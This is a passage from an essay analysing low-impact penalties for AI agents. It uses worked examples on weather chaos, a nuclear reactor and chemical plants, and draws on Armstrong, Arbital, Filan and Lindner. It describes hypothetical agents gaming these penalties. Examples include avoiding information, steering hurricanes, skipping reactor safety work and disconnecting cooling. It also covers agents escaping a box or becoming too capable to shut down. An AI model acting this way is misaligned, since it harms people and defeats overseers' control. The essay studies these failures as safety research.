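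Amodei and colleagues described a similar incentive in a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so might disable its own vision. Another item on Kulveit's list, a penalty for every bit that flips inside the system, would give an agent a second reason not to investigate. His list also includes placing tripwires in parts of the environment unknown to the AI, with large negative rewards for disturbing them. The AI would then have a reason to be careful everywhere, but also a reason to investigate where the tripwires are.

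Armstrong and Levinstein worried about an AI that alters its own predictor, since the AI calculates its own penalty. One reply is that an AI committed to low impact would keep its future versions committed too, but they did not find this fully reassuring. Even a change in how the AI processes its inputs might change the penalty. One of their measures reduces the problem by referring to an ideal predictor:

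R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| )

P is the probability that a reasoner without practical limits would assign to a future g, perhaps fifty years on. X means that the AI was switched on, ¬X means that it was not, and b is background information about the world. E′ is the AI's own estimate of the result. Lazy reasoning no longer lowers the penalty, and neither does leaving a note unread, provided b includes the note's contents.

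The ideal predictor could follow the robot's fingers and work out where every card will land, so it could foresee the effects of a blind reshuffle. This brings back the difficulty that "knowably" was meant to remove. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that such a predictor might always detect that the AI had been active, however little the AI did. They suggested measuring instead how much data from the future the predictor would need to detect this.

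A designer could choose a rule between the two by requiring the checks that a careful person would make. Many courts similarly treat a defendant who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if he had known it. The rule works for the delivery note, which takes a few seconds to read, but less well for the cards, because a robot that has to look at the top card may no longer shuffle the pack.

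## The weather: chaos and deliberate intervention

Hobson's energy rule lets a robot move about normally but forbids a twitch that the robot has calculated will cause a hurricane. In the card example, a machine was needed to turn a small act into a large release of energy, but the atmosphere does this by itself with any act. An ordinary step and the calculated twitch eventually disturb the air about equally, so a rule can distinguish them only by how it compares the world with its baseline.

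### How a sneeze reaches every air molecule

A molecule of air collides with others several billion times a second. Molecules behave roughly like billiard balls: a tiny difference in where two of them touch becomes a larger difference in the angle at which they part, and by the next collision the gap has grown about a hundredfold. Suppose a sneeze across the room shifts one molecule by 10⁻⁴⁰ of its own width. After 20 collisions, which take a few billionths of a second, the shift is as wide as the molecule, and it starts to miss neighbours it would have hit. (These are round figures from the physics of gases, not from the literature on impact measures.)

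Distance gives little protection, because gravity reaches everywhere. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) gives the example of a plant in Armstrong's back garden. If it had been a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. They would also be in different positions if he had merely thought of the right name for the plant instead of the wrong one.

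Disturbances to the air also grow, though far more slowly. If a temperature difference of a billionth of a degree doubled every day, it would reach one degree in a month. After that, storms would form in different places. Naiff and Goel argue that lifting a finger now can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born.

### Measures on which every action scores alike

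The Arbital article on low impact considers several ways to measure impact, and the simplest ones fail because of chaos. One of these is to count the variables that an action affects. Every action affects every particle it can reach, so every action gets the maximum count. In the formula U = u − μR, a penalty R that is the same for every plan doesn't change which plan is best, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. A hard limit on the count also fails, because it would either forbid every action or allow every action.

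Adding up how far atoms move measures the size of each change, and it works for the first few seconds after a sneeze, while most of the air is still nearly where it would have been. A few years later, however, a given nitrogen molecule could be almost anywhere in the atmosphere. The average of all those positions is close to the centre of the Earth, so the molecule's expected distance from its average position is about 6,400 kilometres whatever the agent did, even if it took the null action.

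An ice age that cooled the air by 6 °C would make the atmosphere contract, lowering the average molecule by a little under 200 metres. Counting air alone, the ice age would therefore score slightly less than the sneeze. (This calculation is not in the Arbital article, which makes the general point that a measure can max out in a chaotic system.)

The article also considers a more general measure. It supposes that the agent's model of the world, whatever it is made of, comes with a distance d between any two outcomes. The penalty is then proportional to

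E[ d(outcome of the plan, outcome of doing nothing) ]

The measure is meant to be general because an agent may change its mind about physics. If the measure refers to atoms and the agent decides that only quarks exist, the penalty could fall to zero. A distance that carries over from atoms to quarks to quantum fields would still work after such a change, and designers could test it early on, while the agent still thinks in terms of something like chess moves. But a general distance doesn't solve the weather problem. If the air will end up far from where it would have been whatever the agent does, the agent has little reason not to direct it somewhere useful, for example into a hurricane over a target.

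This failure could stay hidden during testing. A weak agent may model most actions as affecting only a few nearby things, so the penalty steers it towards plans with few side effects. A more capable agent learns that every action affects everything, and its penalty stops distinguishing between plans. The article warns that the penalty might fail only after the agent has become too intelligent to shut down.

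### Compare the forecasts, not the outcomes

Armstrong's remedy depends on the order of two operations. He imagined a "master" AI that takes a single action, writing the source code S of a "disciple" AI that will go out and act. The code travels down a wire, where a random event X usually lets it through (X = 1) and occasionally erases it (X = 0). The master has evidence e about the world, and its penalty is

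∫ |P(e, S, 1)(W) − P(e, S, 0)(W)| dW

Here W is a group of similar worlds, and P(e, S, 1)(W) is the probability the master assigns to that group if the code gets through. The worlds have to be grouped (coarse-grained) because any exactly specified world either contains the disciple or doesn't, so its probability is close to zero under at least one value of X.

Armstrong specified that the master should estimate the two probabilities separately and then take the difference. If it estimated the difference directly, chaos would distort the result. For example, the master may expect that releasing the disciple will move a hurricane from one place to another. Even if it could not predict where, it would estimate that the two worlds differ a great deal.

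Applied to energy, the two orders give the two measures that scored the reshuffled cards differently:

Forecast comparison: |E[energy | act] − E[energy | no act]|

Outcome comparison: E|energy after act − energy after no act|

The energy rule as written down earlier, with expected energies in each place, is a forecast comparison. Arbital's expected distance is an outcome comparison.

Suppose a region has a 10% chance of a hurricane next year whether or not a robot sneezes. Chaos makes the outcomes with and without the sneeze independent. If H is the energy of the hurricane, the forecast comparison gives |0.1H − 0.1H| = 0. The outcome comparison gives 0.18H, because the probability that the hurricane occurs in exactly one of the two cases is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the robot has instead worked out a twitch that makes the hurricane certain, the forecast comparison gives |H − 0.1H| = 0.9H.

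Adding an act that makes the hurricane impossible brings out a further difference:

| Act | Chance of a hurricane | Forecast comparison | Outcome comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | 10% | 0 | 0.18H |
| Preventing any hurricane | 0% | 0.1H | 0.1H |
| Twitching to cause a hurricane | 100% | 0.9H | 0.9H |

Under the outcome comparison, taking control of the weather counts as a smaller side effect than sneezing. The Arbital article gives an earlier example of this kind of incentive, in which an AI builds a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather again.

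The outcome comparison has another weakness. It requires the joint probability of what happens in two worlds, only one of which will exist, so no observation can check whether the outcomes are independent. The forecast comparison needs only one forecast for each world. The two comparisons are easy to confuse. Naiff and Goel say that impact should mean predictable impact, but their example measure, the expected largest difference between two sets of features, averages over differences in outcomes. With a chaotic baseline, this measure would penalise even an act as trivial as a sneeze.

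### How much energy is in a hurricane?

According to NOAA, the United States agency that forecasts hurricanes, an average hurricane drops 1.5 centimetres of rain a day over a circle with a radius of 665 kilometres. Water vapour releases 5.2 × 10¹⁹ joules of heat a day as it condenses into this rain. If H is one day's heat, a sneeze scores 9.4 × 10¹⁸ joules on the outcome comparison, about as much as 22,000 of the 100-kiloton warheads mentioned earlier.

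A hurricane's winds carry much less energy than the heat it releases. HowStuffWorks' *How much energy in a hurricane?* cites a NOAA Atlantic laboratory figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁷ joules a day for the winds of a typical mature hurricane, which is a quarter of one percent of the heat. Benningfield's *Raw Power* puts the share at about one percent. The article *hurricane power* argues that the heat is perhaps not a meaningful measure, since most of it goes into raising air. Moist air flowing over a mountain also releases a great deal of heat, even though the flow requires work instead of supplying it. According to the article, a better measure is the rate at which a hurricane generates wind energy, which in a steady storm equals the rate at which friction destroys it.

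Hobson's word "affect" does not specify which figure to use. The choice hardly matters in this example, because the sneeze still scores as much as 56 warheads when only wind energy is counted. It matters more for a rule with a carefully chosen limit, because using the wrong figure could make the limit 400 times too strict or too lax.

### Does quantum randomness wash the effects out?

The forecast comparison gives a sneeze a score of zero only if the agent's two forecasts are the same. In the comments under Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky doubted that they would be. He argued that even switching transistors inside a sealed box would eventually have large effects outside it. He expected coarse-grained measures to lead an AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects and force the world back onto its original path.

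Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the penalty refers to the AI's beliefs. Shuffling electrons may well change the weather, but it does not change the probability the AI gives to any particular weather. He thought the argument might hold even for an omniscient observer, because a chaotic system with plenty of random input settles into a stable distribution of outcomes. He wrote that what he did today would not significantly affect the odds of a coin he flipped tomorrow. Another commenter asked whether quantum mechanics supplies that randomness, and someone objected that butterfly effects should carry over to the many worlds of quantum theory. Christiano thought that a standard measure of the distance between quantum states would show no butterfly effect outside the box, but he was not "super confident".

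Yudkowsky answered with a story in which someone asks an AI whether a certain computer program will ever halt. The AI answers yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

To explain why an AI could not realise this, Christiano suggested thinking of a hurricane as an "exclusive or" of a million events, which means that reversing any one of them reverses whether the hurricane happens. Suppose that the agent controls one event and predicts each of n others with an error rate ε. Reversing its own event then changes the probability of a hurricane by

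(1 − 2ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 other events, the change in probability is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplied by the heat a hurricane releases in a day, that gives 88 billion joules, enough to exceed any household limit. With Christiano's million events, the change is about 10⁻⁸⁷⁷⁴, too small to matter even when multiplied by all the energy on Earth. He added that quantum randomness isn't essential. In a deterministic world, a result from complexity theory called Yao's XOR lemma leads to the same conclusion for an agent with limited computing power.

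A commenter, wedrifid, objected that the "background probability" of a hurricane only reflects someone's ignorance. In the story, the sneeze does prevent the hurricane. Wedrifid accepted that predicting this would be exponentially difficult, and so offered a different chain of events, in which the AI's answer amounts to a proof of a theorem that leads to new applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. An AI that understands people could foresee all this without tracking air molecules. Yudkowsky agreed that one predictable effect of this kind is enough to make the scheme fail.

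Christiano has the better argument about the weather, at least over months, because steering it that far ahead would require almost perfect knowledge of an immense number of independent events. His argument does not extend to effects that pass through people and institutions, which often respond to a small cause in a predictable way. Quantum randomness matters mainly for measures that refer to an ideal predictor. Such a predictor could trace every storm back to the sneeze in a deterministic world, but quantum events would limit what it could foresee. An ordinary agent could not make such predictions even in a deterministic world.

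### Two ways to cool a data centre

Filan turned the Arbital article's remarks about weather into two test cases, both about an AI whose task is to cool a data centre.

In one case, the AI can do nothing, cool the data centre normally, or start an ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. Filan assumed that the ice age would change the positions and momenta of air molecules by the same amount as normal cooling. The AI should cool the data centre normally. He suggested that a measure could get this right by using averages over regions instead of individual momenta, or by using the features people use to describe the world.

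The energy rule also gives the right answer, provided it compares forecasts. (The figures here are not Filan's.) A 100-megawatt data centre gives off about 3 × 10¹⁵ joules of heat a year. Cooling the atmosphere by 6 °C removes about 3 × 10²² joules from the air, ten million times as much, and the oceans would lose far more. A single worldwide average temperature is enough to predict this, without knowing where any molecule will go.

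A worldwide average is not enough for the other case, in which almost anything the AI does causes some hurricanes and prevents others, so the total number stays roughly constant. Normal cooling produces hurricanes that hit uninhabited land of little economic value. The AI could instead engulf industrial countries in hurricanes, which would destroy their ability to emit greenhouse gases, making the data centre easier to cool. Filan again prefers normal cooling.

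For a worked version, suppose that ten equally strong hurricanes a year strike either an empty coast or an industrial one. If the AI does nothing, it expects eight on the empty coast and two on the industrial one. Normal cooling scrambles the individual storms but leaves these expectations alone. Redirecting the storms sends all ten to the industrial coast. Worldwide, the expected energy is 10H in every case, so a rule that uses totals scores the attack as zero. Comparing each coast separately gives

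½(|0 − 8| + |10 − 2|)H = 8H

for the attack and zero for normal cooling. The outcome comparison would also notice the attack, but it would charge normal cooling about 1.4H, because the number of storms on each coast varies from year to year. The AI would then have a reason not to cool the data centre at all.

The rule also has to compare each period separately. Otherwise an agent could delay a hurricane from a week when an area is evacuated to a week when it is crowded without changing the month's total.

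### What the choice of regions assumes

Dividing the world into regions is a physical form of coarse-graining, and physics offers some guidance on how to do it. Armstrong's example is a box with two gases in compartments of equal size, just before someone removes the partition. The average pressure is worth recording because it is useful for predicting what happens next, while the separate pressures will soon stop mattering. An AI that cannot predict chaotic systems in detail has to track such averages anyway, and Armstrong suggested that the way it compresses its description of the world would show which facts are important.

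But the averages that last are not always the ones people care about. Suppose the rule uses squares 100 kilometres wide and an agent steers the eye of a hurricane 30 kilometres, from a marsh to a port in the same square. The energy in the square is unchanged, so the agent scores nothing. Smaller squares would detect the move, but an agent that steered the eye from the port to the marsh would get the same score. Any grid that treats equal areas alike gives a joule the same weight wherever it lands. Armstrong acknowledged that coarse-graining can err in both ways, by grouping together worlds that people would find very different and by separating worlds they would consider virtually the same.

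Armstrong and Levinstein had a partial answer. The variables don't have to be important in themselves, because their purpose is to catch an AI before it makes sweeping changes. An AI that took over the world would disturb so many different measurements that it could hardly keep them all steady. Armstrong and Levinstein excluded variables tied too closely to the AI's being switched on, such as its own electricity consumption. The whole county's consumption can be used if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Naiff and Goel similarly point out that people would consider the moon's disappearance a high impact even if they didn't care about the moon, because it would affect things they do care about.

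This is a good defence against an AI that reorganises the planet, but a much weaker one against an AI that steers a single hurricane 30 kilometres, because that change may leave almost all of a billion measurements within their usual range.

### Many small shifts

The forecast comparison multiplies energy by a change in probability, and a hurricane has so much energy that even tiny changes in its probability matter. Under the one-million-joule limit used for the cards, a robot may not knowingly change the chance of a hurricane by more than about two parts in 100 trillion. No realistic forecast is that precise. Suppose the robot estimates each probability by running 10,000 simulations with the sneeze and 10,000 without it. The two estimates will typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points by chance alone, which the rule would count as 2.2 × 10¹⁷ joules. Bringing the error below the limit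 would take around 5 × 10²⁶ simulations of each kind.

A designer could tell the robot to ignore differences that may be noise. But if the tolerance is half a percentage point, 180 deliberate steps could raise the chance of a hurricane from 10% to 100%. Every step stays within the tolerance under the stepwise inaction baseline, whereas under the inaction baseline the shifts add up and the rule stops the robot after the first step. Neither baseline helps if 180 robots take one step each. Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. They suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they do, but described this as a patch for one problem rather than a general solution.

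An action can also slightly raise the risk to each of many people. The Arbital article asks whether a rule limited to foreseeable effects would let an agent release environmental poisons as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Suppose a poison will kill 1,000 people in a city of a million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the agent can still predict the total. To detect this harm, a forecast comparison has to include the city's death toll, because no one person's chances change much.

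Armstrong and Levinstein's own formula has a related weakness. In the notation introduced for the cards, it is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a complete list of values for all the chosen variables, and the maximum runs over every possible list. With only 1,000 variables that each behave like a fair coin, every list has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. An AI could replace all the likely futures with entirely different ones, and as long as the new ones were equally numerous, R would stay near zero. Armstrong's 2012 formula avoids this because it adds the differences up. The later paper does allow for "softer" versions of the maximum.

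### Preventing a hurricane

As with the nuclear bucket, preventing a release of energy scores the same as causing one. If forecasters give a hurricane a 90% chance of striking a city and an agent makes it dissipate harmlessly at sea, the agent scores 0.9H, the same as the robot whose twitch causes a hurricane, so the rule forbids both. The rule allows the agent to warn the city, because a warning takes almost no energy and leaves the hurricane unchanged.

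Some designers might accept this, since an AI that rearranges the weather on its own initiative is worrying even when it means well. The heat also has to go somewhere. Landsea's *How much energy does a hurricane release?* describes a hurricane as roughly a heat engine, and if the engine stops, the warm water that would have fed it may feed another storm. A rule that counted only increases in energy would let an agent stop the hurricane, but would also let it cut off a hospital's power supply.

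### A forecaster that keeps improving

The energy rule allows ordinary movement only while the agent can't foresee its effect on the weather. Suppose the agent learns that walking to the left of a tree instead of standing still raises the chance of a hurricane next month by a hundredth of a percentage point. That is an expected change of 5 × 10¹⁵ joules, as much energy as a dozen nuclear warheads release. Walking to the right may lower the chance by as much, and the rule forbids that too, so an agent with a good enough model of the weather would be allowed only to do nothing.

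Armstrong accepted this outcome in the discussion of his post. He wrote that if an AI could work out the butterfly effect for one of its measurements, it would do nothing, which is safe but useless. He therefore wanted measurements that are too chaotic to predict after a small disturbance but respond predictably to a large one. He called this "a tall order". For instance, the Dow Jones average might be a poor choice because an AI could predict how the success of an AI project would move the average, though perhaps not how that success would change its volatility.

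Naiff and Goel make the more general point that an agent's idea of low impact should not drift away from the human one as the agent learns more about the world. They found little research on how to prevent this.

A designer could calculate impact with a fixed weather model, however much the agent itself learns. This would still allow the agent to walk around trees, but it would also allow a twitch that the agent knows will cause a hurricane, if the fixed model cannot predict the hurricane.

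## Nuclear and chemical plants: when the task itself is hazardous

In the examples so far, the agent's task takes little energy, and any large release is an accident. But a nuclear power station's task is to release large amounts of energy, and a chemical plant may produce poisons in normal operation. Doctors and engineers studied such hazards long before anyone worried about AI agents, and some of their conclusions support the energy rule.

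### Injury as a transfer of energy

The best case for measuring harm in joules comes from research on injuries. William Haddon, a physician who headed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, made this case in *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies* (1973). As Runyan and Baker (2009) explain in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, Haddon held that damage to the body results when energy reaches it in quantities or at rates it cannot withstand. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon credited the psychologist James J. Gibson with having the idea first. Gibson had written in 1961 that only an exchange of energy can injure a living thing, and Haddon independently reached much the same view three months later.

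Haddon modeled injury on infectious disease. A broken leg requires a transfer of mechanical energy, just as malaria requires the malaria parasite. Mosquitoes carry the parasite, as power lines carry electricity and hot rivets carry heat. An earlier researcher, John Gordon, had compared the germ to a loose board that causes a fall at home. Haddon thought this was a mistake, because people can injure themselves without a loose board.

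If every physical injury requires energy, a strict enough energy limit would prevent them all, but it would have to be very strict. The powder in a pistol cartridge holds roughly 2,000 joules, so the one-million-joule limit used for the cards would allow about 500 shots.

A large amount of energy can also be harmless. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, cite John Stapp, who stopped from 632 miles an hour in 1.4 seconds, properly strapped in, without permanent injury. A man of 80 kilograms loses about 3.2 million joules in such a stop. A ten-metre fall onto concrete involves less than 8,000 joules and can kill the same man. Haddon therefore stressed how fast the energy is transferred and the threshold at which the body is injured.

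Haddon also recognised harms that are not caused by delivering energy to the body. Carbon monoxide, cyanide and drowning interfere with the body's own exchange of energy, and frostbite comes from a lack of heat. A fraction of a gram of cyanide can kill an adult while delivering almost no energy.

He listed ten ways to reduce damage. One is to avoid creating the hazard at all (by not producing plutonium, for example), and another is to create less of it. One can also keep a hazard contained, as with impounded nuclear waste, or control how fast it escapes, as control rods do in a reactor. Two more ways are to separate people from it by distance, as in an evacuation, or by a barrier, such as a containment building. The remaining strategies make the hazard less dangerous or its potential victims tougher, limit damage that has begun, and repair it afterwards.

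The energy rule corresponds to the first two strategies. The other eight leave the energy where it is and manage it, which is what a power station needs. Haddon warned that his list was an aid to thinking about the options, not a formula for particular cases. The list has lasted well in industry. *Prioritization of control measures in leakage scenario using Hendershot theory and FBWM-TOPSIS* (2024), a paper on leaks from chemical tanks, describes safety barriers using an energy model that it credits to Gibson and Haddon.

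### The unfinished power station

One of Filan's test cases for impact measures came from Adam Gleave. An AI tasked with building a working nuclear power station has built most of it, and the reactor will soon start running, but the safety features are unfinished. If the AI stops now, the station will release dangerous radiation into the surrounding area. Filan wants the AI to finish the safety features.

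The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, penalises this. To see why, give the leak a size of 100 units and ignore all other effects:

1. Before the AI completes the reactor, doing nothing leads to no leak. Completing the reactor and then doing nothing leads to a leak of 100, so the AI incurs a penalty of 100.
2. Once the reactor is complete, doing nothing leads to a leak of 100. Finishing the safety features leads to no leak. The difference is again 100, and the AI incurs a second penalty of 100.

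The AI therefore receives a penalty of 200 for building a safe station and 100 for building a dangerous one and abandoning it. If it has already collected its reward for a working reactor, it has no reason to finish the station. The inaction baseline works better here. There would have been no leak if the AI had never acted, so the penalty is zero for a finished station and 100 for an abandoned one.

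The second penalty appears because the measure counts improvements as well as losses. Lindner and colleagues write a common form of impact measure as

d = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here, s is the state that follows the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, Vₓ is the value of a state for some goal x, and wₓ is that goal's weight. The function f turns the difference in value into a penalty. AUP uses the absolute value for f, so it penalises gains and losses alike. If f counted only losses, finishing the safety features would incur no penalty, but the AI would still gain nothing under the measure by finishing them, because it cannot recover the first 100.

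The first penalty arises because the forecast assumes the AI will stop after its current action. Lindner and colleagues compare this to an agent that can jump but cannot plan its landing. They suggest basing the forecast on the agent's actual plan. An AI that intended to finish the station would then receive no penalty for completing the reactor, but it would still receive a penalty of 100 for finishing the safety features, because the baseline at that point is still a leak.

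A designer might try to remove this penalty too by changing the baseline to a short pause, after which the AI carries on with its plan. Both futures would then contain a safe station, so the penalty would disappear, but so would the penalty for a planned disaster. An AI that plans to flood a valley would compare opening the gate today with opening it tomorrow and find almost no difference.

Filan concluded more generally that an AI that fails this case would not usually prevent a harmful side effect that it discovers only after causing it. Such an AI also could not carry out any task that would become impossible if someone disabled the AI partway through.

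If an AI takes over from human operators at a power station that is already running, the inaction baseline, in which the AI never acted, may mean a reactor with nobody at the controls. Lindner and colleagues raised the same problem with a car on a highway. They suggest that experts could design a safe default policy to use as the baseline, but they say this can take a long time and is not always feasible.

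### Three acts at a three-gigawatt reactor

The energy rule can be tested on a large reactor that produces 3 gigawatts of heat and converts about a third of it into electricity. This comes to 2.6 × 10¹⁴ joules of heat a day, or 9.5 × 10¹⁶ a year. (Neither Hobson nor Filan made the calculations that follow.)

Suppose first that the agent's task is to start and run the reactor. If the agent does nothing, the reactor stays idle and the energy stays in the fuel. Running at full power exceeds the one-million-joule limit in a third of a millisecond, so the rule forbids the agent to do its job. Raising the limit to cover a year's operation would also let the agent set off more than 200 of the 100-kiloton warheads mentioned earlier.

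Suppose the agent can finish the safety features of Filan's station. The 1986 Chernobyl accident released about 85 petabecquerels of caesium-137, one of the main long-lived contaminants. As this caesium decays over the centuries, it will give off about 1.5 × 10¹³ joules, an amount of energy the reactor produces in less than an hour and a half. If the safety features would prevent a leak of that size, a comparison with doing nothing counts all of this energy against the agent, and the one-million-joule limit forbids the work. A limit high enough for one day of normal operation would permit the work, but also a leak of 17 times as much caesium as escaped from Chernobyl.

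A measure in joules is particularly unsuitable for radiation. A whole-body dose of four joules per kilogram kills roughly half the people who receive it if they are not treated. For an adult of 80 kilograms, this is 320 joules, enough to warm the body by about a thousandth of a degree.

The third act is an emergency shutdown. Control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The falling rods release only around 100,000 joules, but compared with letting the reactor run, the shutdown prevents the release of about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ joules in the first day. The agent can predict this very well, so a literal reading of the rule may forbid it to press the button. It is less clear whether the rule forbids the shutdown if an automatic system would have stopped the reactor a second later, because the agent's decision then changes the outcome by only about 3 billion joules, though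 this is still 3,000 times the one-million-joule limit.

After the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, initially at about 6% of full power. In the first day, it releases enough heat to boil away more than 600 tonnes of water. If the agent has to run the cooling pumps, it redirects this heat too and breaks the limit again.

The choice of baseline can determine whether running the reactor or stopping it counts as an impact. Suppose the agent has already started the reactor, and the control system will hold it steady if the agent now does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, leaving the reactor running adds no impact, but the agent may not shut it down. Under the inaction baseline, the reactor would have stood idle, so each further day of operation adds to the agent's impact and a shutdown brings the world closer to the baseline. The inaction baseline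 is safer in an emergency, but the agent can never start the reactor under it.

### Exempting the assigned task

An obvious fix is to exempt the changes the task requires. Armstrong and Levinstein considered "targeted loopholes" of this kind, which would let an otherwise low-impact AI have one specific large effect. The designer would remove from the energy rule's formula the entries that the task is supposed to change, such as the energy in the fuel, steam, electricity grid and cooling water.

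The agent can do harm within the exemption. The reactor must release about 2 gigawatts of heat somewhere other than the grid. If all of it goes into a river flowing at 200 tonnes a second, the river warms by about 2.4 °C. In a drought that cuts the flow to 50 tonnes a second, the same heat warms the river by nearly 10 °C and may kill most of the fish. The exemption covers this because the designer's list included the cooling water. An exemption for any energy the fuel releases would also cover a meltdown.

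A designer could narrow the exemption, for example by allowing up to 3 gigawatts, only through the steam generators, and only while pressures and temperatures stay within stated bounds. Engineers already write operating limits like these for each reactor. They work well, but once the exemption includes them, the plant's own limits are preventing the accident, and the general rule about energy adds little.

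An exemption can also give the agent a reason not to stop. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that is allowed to run the reactor without penalty is still penalized for shutting it down, because a shutdown is not part of producing electricity. The designer has to exempt shutdowns separately, but an agent with both exemptions could cut off a city's power on a winter night without breaking the rule.

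### Counting only releases

Another fix is to count energy only when it escapes from where people meant it to stay, which is close to how safety engineers think. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* (2023) notes that a worker may be injured by the same energy that, under control, the work requires. The paper uses "barrier" for something that prevents an uncontrolled release or keeps the energy from reaching a person. If the rule counted only uncontrolled releases, the agent could run the reactor, finish the safety features and shut the reactor down.

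Such a rule may not stop an agent from weakening a barrier if nothing is released at the time. Suppose the agent disconnects a nuclear plant's emergency cooling to save maintenance costs. If the plant has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of needing that cooling, and lacking it would cause a caesium leak on the scale of Chernobyl, the expected release is 1.5 billion joules a year. A tonne of steam escaping through a faulty valve carries about 2.7 billion joules, so a limit high enough to allow the steam leak would also allow the agent to disconnect the cooling.

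The word "uncontrolled" also brings back the preferences that Hobson wanted to leave out. A demolition crew and a bomber may bring down identical buildings with identical charges, and the difference is who agreed to it. The paper on construction describes injury as the result of an "unwanted" transfer of energy to the body, but physics cannot determine which transfers are unwanted. Engineers can easily tell because they know what a building site is for and who is supposed to be on it, and an agent would need the same information.

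### Asking a human

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact score could prompt the agent to consult its designer, instead of just counting against the plan. They thought this might help when the task's reward conflicts with the penalty, as it does at a reactor. The agent would have plenty of time to describe its plan and wait for an answer before starting the reactor.

Once the reactor is running, the agent crosses a one-million-joule limit 3,000 times a second, so nobody can approve each crossing. The human has to approve a whole course of action in advance, which amounts to exempting the task from the limit. In an emergency there may be no time to ask for approval. The final surge of power at Chernobyl took seconds, and modern reactors have automatic systems that shut them down without waiting for an operator.

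One sensible arrangement lets the agent shut the reactor down at any time but requires permission to start it again. This assumes that a stopped plant is safer than a running one. That is usually true of a nuclear reactor with working pumps, but some chemical reactors overheat if the stirring stops, and a power grid may fail if it loses a gigawatt without warning. Engineers therefore decide on a safe state for each plant separately.

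Having the agent ask before it exceeds the limit also does not prevent harms that fall below the limit, because the agent never asks about them. This matters most for poisons, which can do a lot of damage with very little energy.

### Less waste, more poison

Measuring matter instead of energy does not solve the problem of poisons, as an example from Lindner and colleagues shows. An AI runs a plant that can make its product through various reactions, each with different waste. The AI is rewarded in proportion to the production rate and penalized in proportion to the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. Some of the waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic. The penalty gives the AI a reason to choose the reaction with the least waste by mass, even if most of that waste is toxic.

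For a version with numbers, suppose that one reaction makes ten tonnes of product a day and releases one tonne of chlorine, and another makes the same amount and releases eight tonnes of oxygen. With the reward measured in tonnes of product, the scores are

Chlorine: U = 10 − μ

Oxygen: U = 10 − 8μ

For every positive μ, the AI prefers the chlorine reaction to the oxygen reaction. Above μ = 10 it prefers to leave the plant idle, so no setting makes it choose the oxygen reaction. Lindner and colleagues also conclude that adjusting the size of the penalty is not a satisfactory solution. The energy rule does no better, because neither gas burns in air and releasing either one affects little energy.

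### How European law weighs a tonne

Regulators of hazardous plants face a similar choice of units. The European Union's Seveso III Directive places duties on sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. It sets a lower and an upper threshold, in tonnes, for each substance or hazard class. Sites above the upper threshold have the strictest duties, including a detailed safety report. The AI literature does not discuss the Directive as an impact measure, but it is a useful comparison because its thresholds depend on the substance.

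| Substance | Upper threshold in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Arsenic trioxide | 0.1 |
| Arsenic pentoxide | 2 |
| Chlorine | 25 |
| Hydrogen | 50 |
| Bromine | 100 |
| Oxygen | 2,000 |
| Petrol | 25,000 |

A tonne of arsenic trioxide therefore counts as much as 250,000 tonnes of petrol, although it does not burn. Even among fuels, the thresholds are not proportional to energy. Burning the threshold amount of petrol (25,000 tonnes) releases about 180 times as much heat as burning the threshold amount of hydrogen (50 tonnes), but hydrogen ignites more easily and leaks through smaller gaps. Ammonium nitrate has four different upper thresholds, from 50 tonnes for rejected material and fertiliser that fails the safety requirements to 10,000 tonnes for one class of fertiliser.

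The Directive also has a rule for mixtures of hazards. If no single substance reaches its threshold, the site still has upper-tier duties when

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

where each q is the quantity of a substance on the site and each Q is its upper threshold. Regulators calculate the sum separately for dangers to health, physical dangers such as fire, and dangers to the environment. For example, 15 tonnes of chlorine and 50 tonnes of bromine give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the site falls under the stricter rules even though it holds less than the threshold of each.

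The same fractions would fix the problem in the chemical example. If each tonne of waste counts as 1/Q, the chlorine reaction has an impact of 1/25, or 0.04, and the oxygen reaction 8/2,000, or 0.004. The AI then chooses the oxygen reaction for every positive μ and keeps the plant running until μ reaches 2,500. These fractions serve the same purpose as the weights that Krakovna proposed for the bucket. They contain human judgements about harm, but regulators have already made and published those judgements.

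The thresholds were designed around how much a site stores and what might happen in a major accident, so they don't cover what it releases every day. Carbon dioxide is not on the list, so an AI that used only these weights could emit any amount of it without penalty. The Directive also excludes hazards from ionising radiation, which come under separate laws. A penalty on all change would also discourage good side effects. Lindner and colleagues would want the AI to capture carbon dioxide if it discovered a way to do so at no cost, but the penalty would give it a reason not to.

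The AI in their example may discover reactions whose waste nobody has tested, which is a harder problem. If unlisted substances have no weight, the AI does best by choosing an unlisted one and not investigating it, like the robot that leaves the delivery note unread. The Directive provisionally assigns unclassified substances, including waste, to the most similar category. A designer could use a stricter rule and place everything untested in the most toxic general class, which has an upper threshold of 20 tonnes. The AI would then have a reason to test what it releases, since the result could lower its penalty.

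## A cauldron and a strawberry: limits on energy use and entropy

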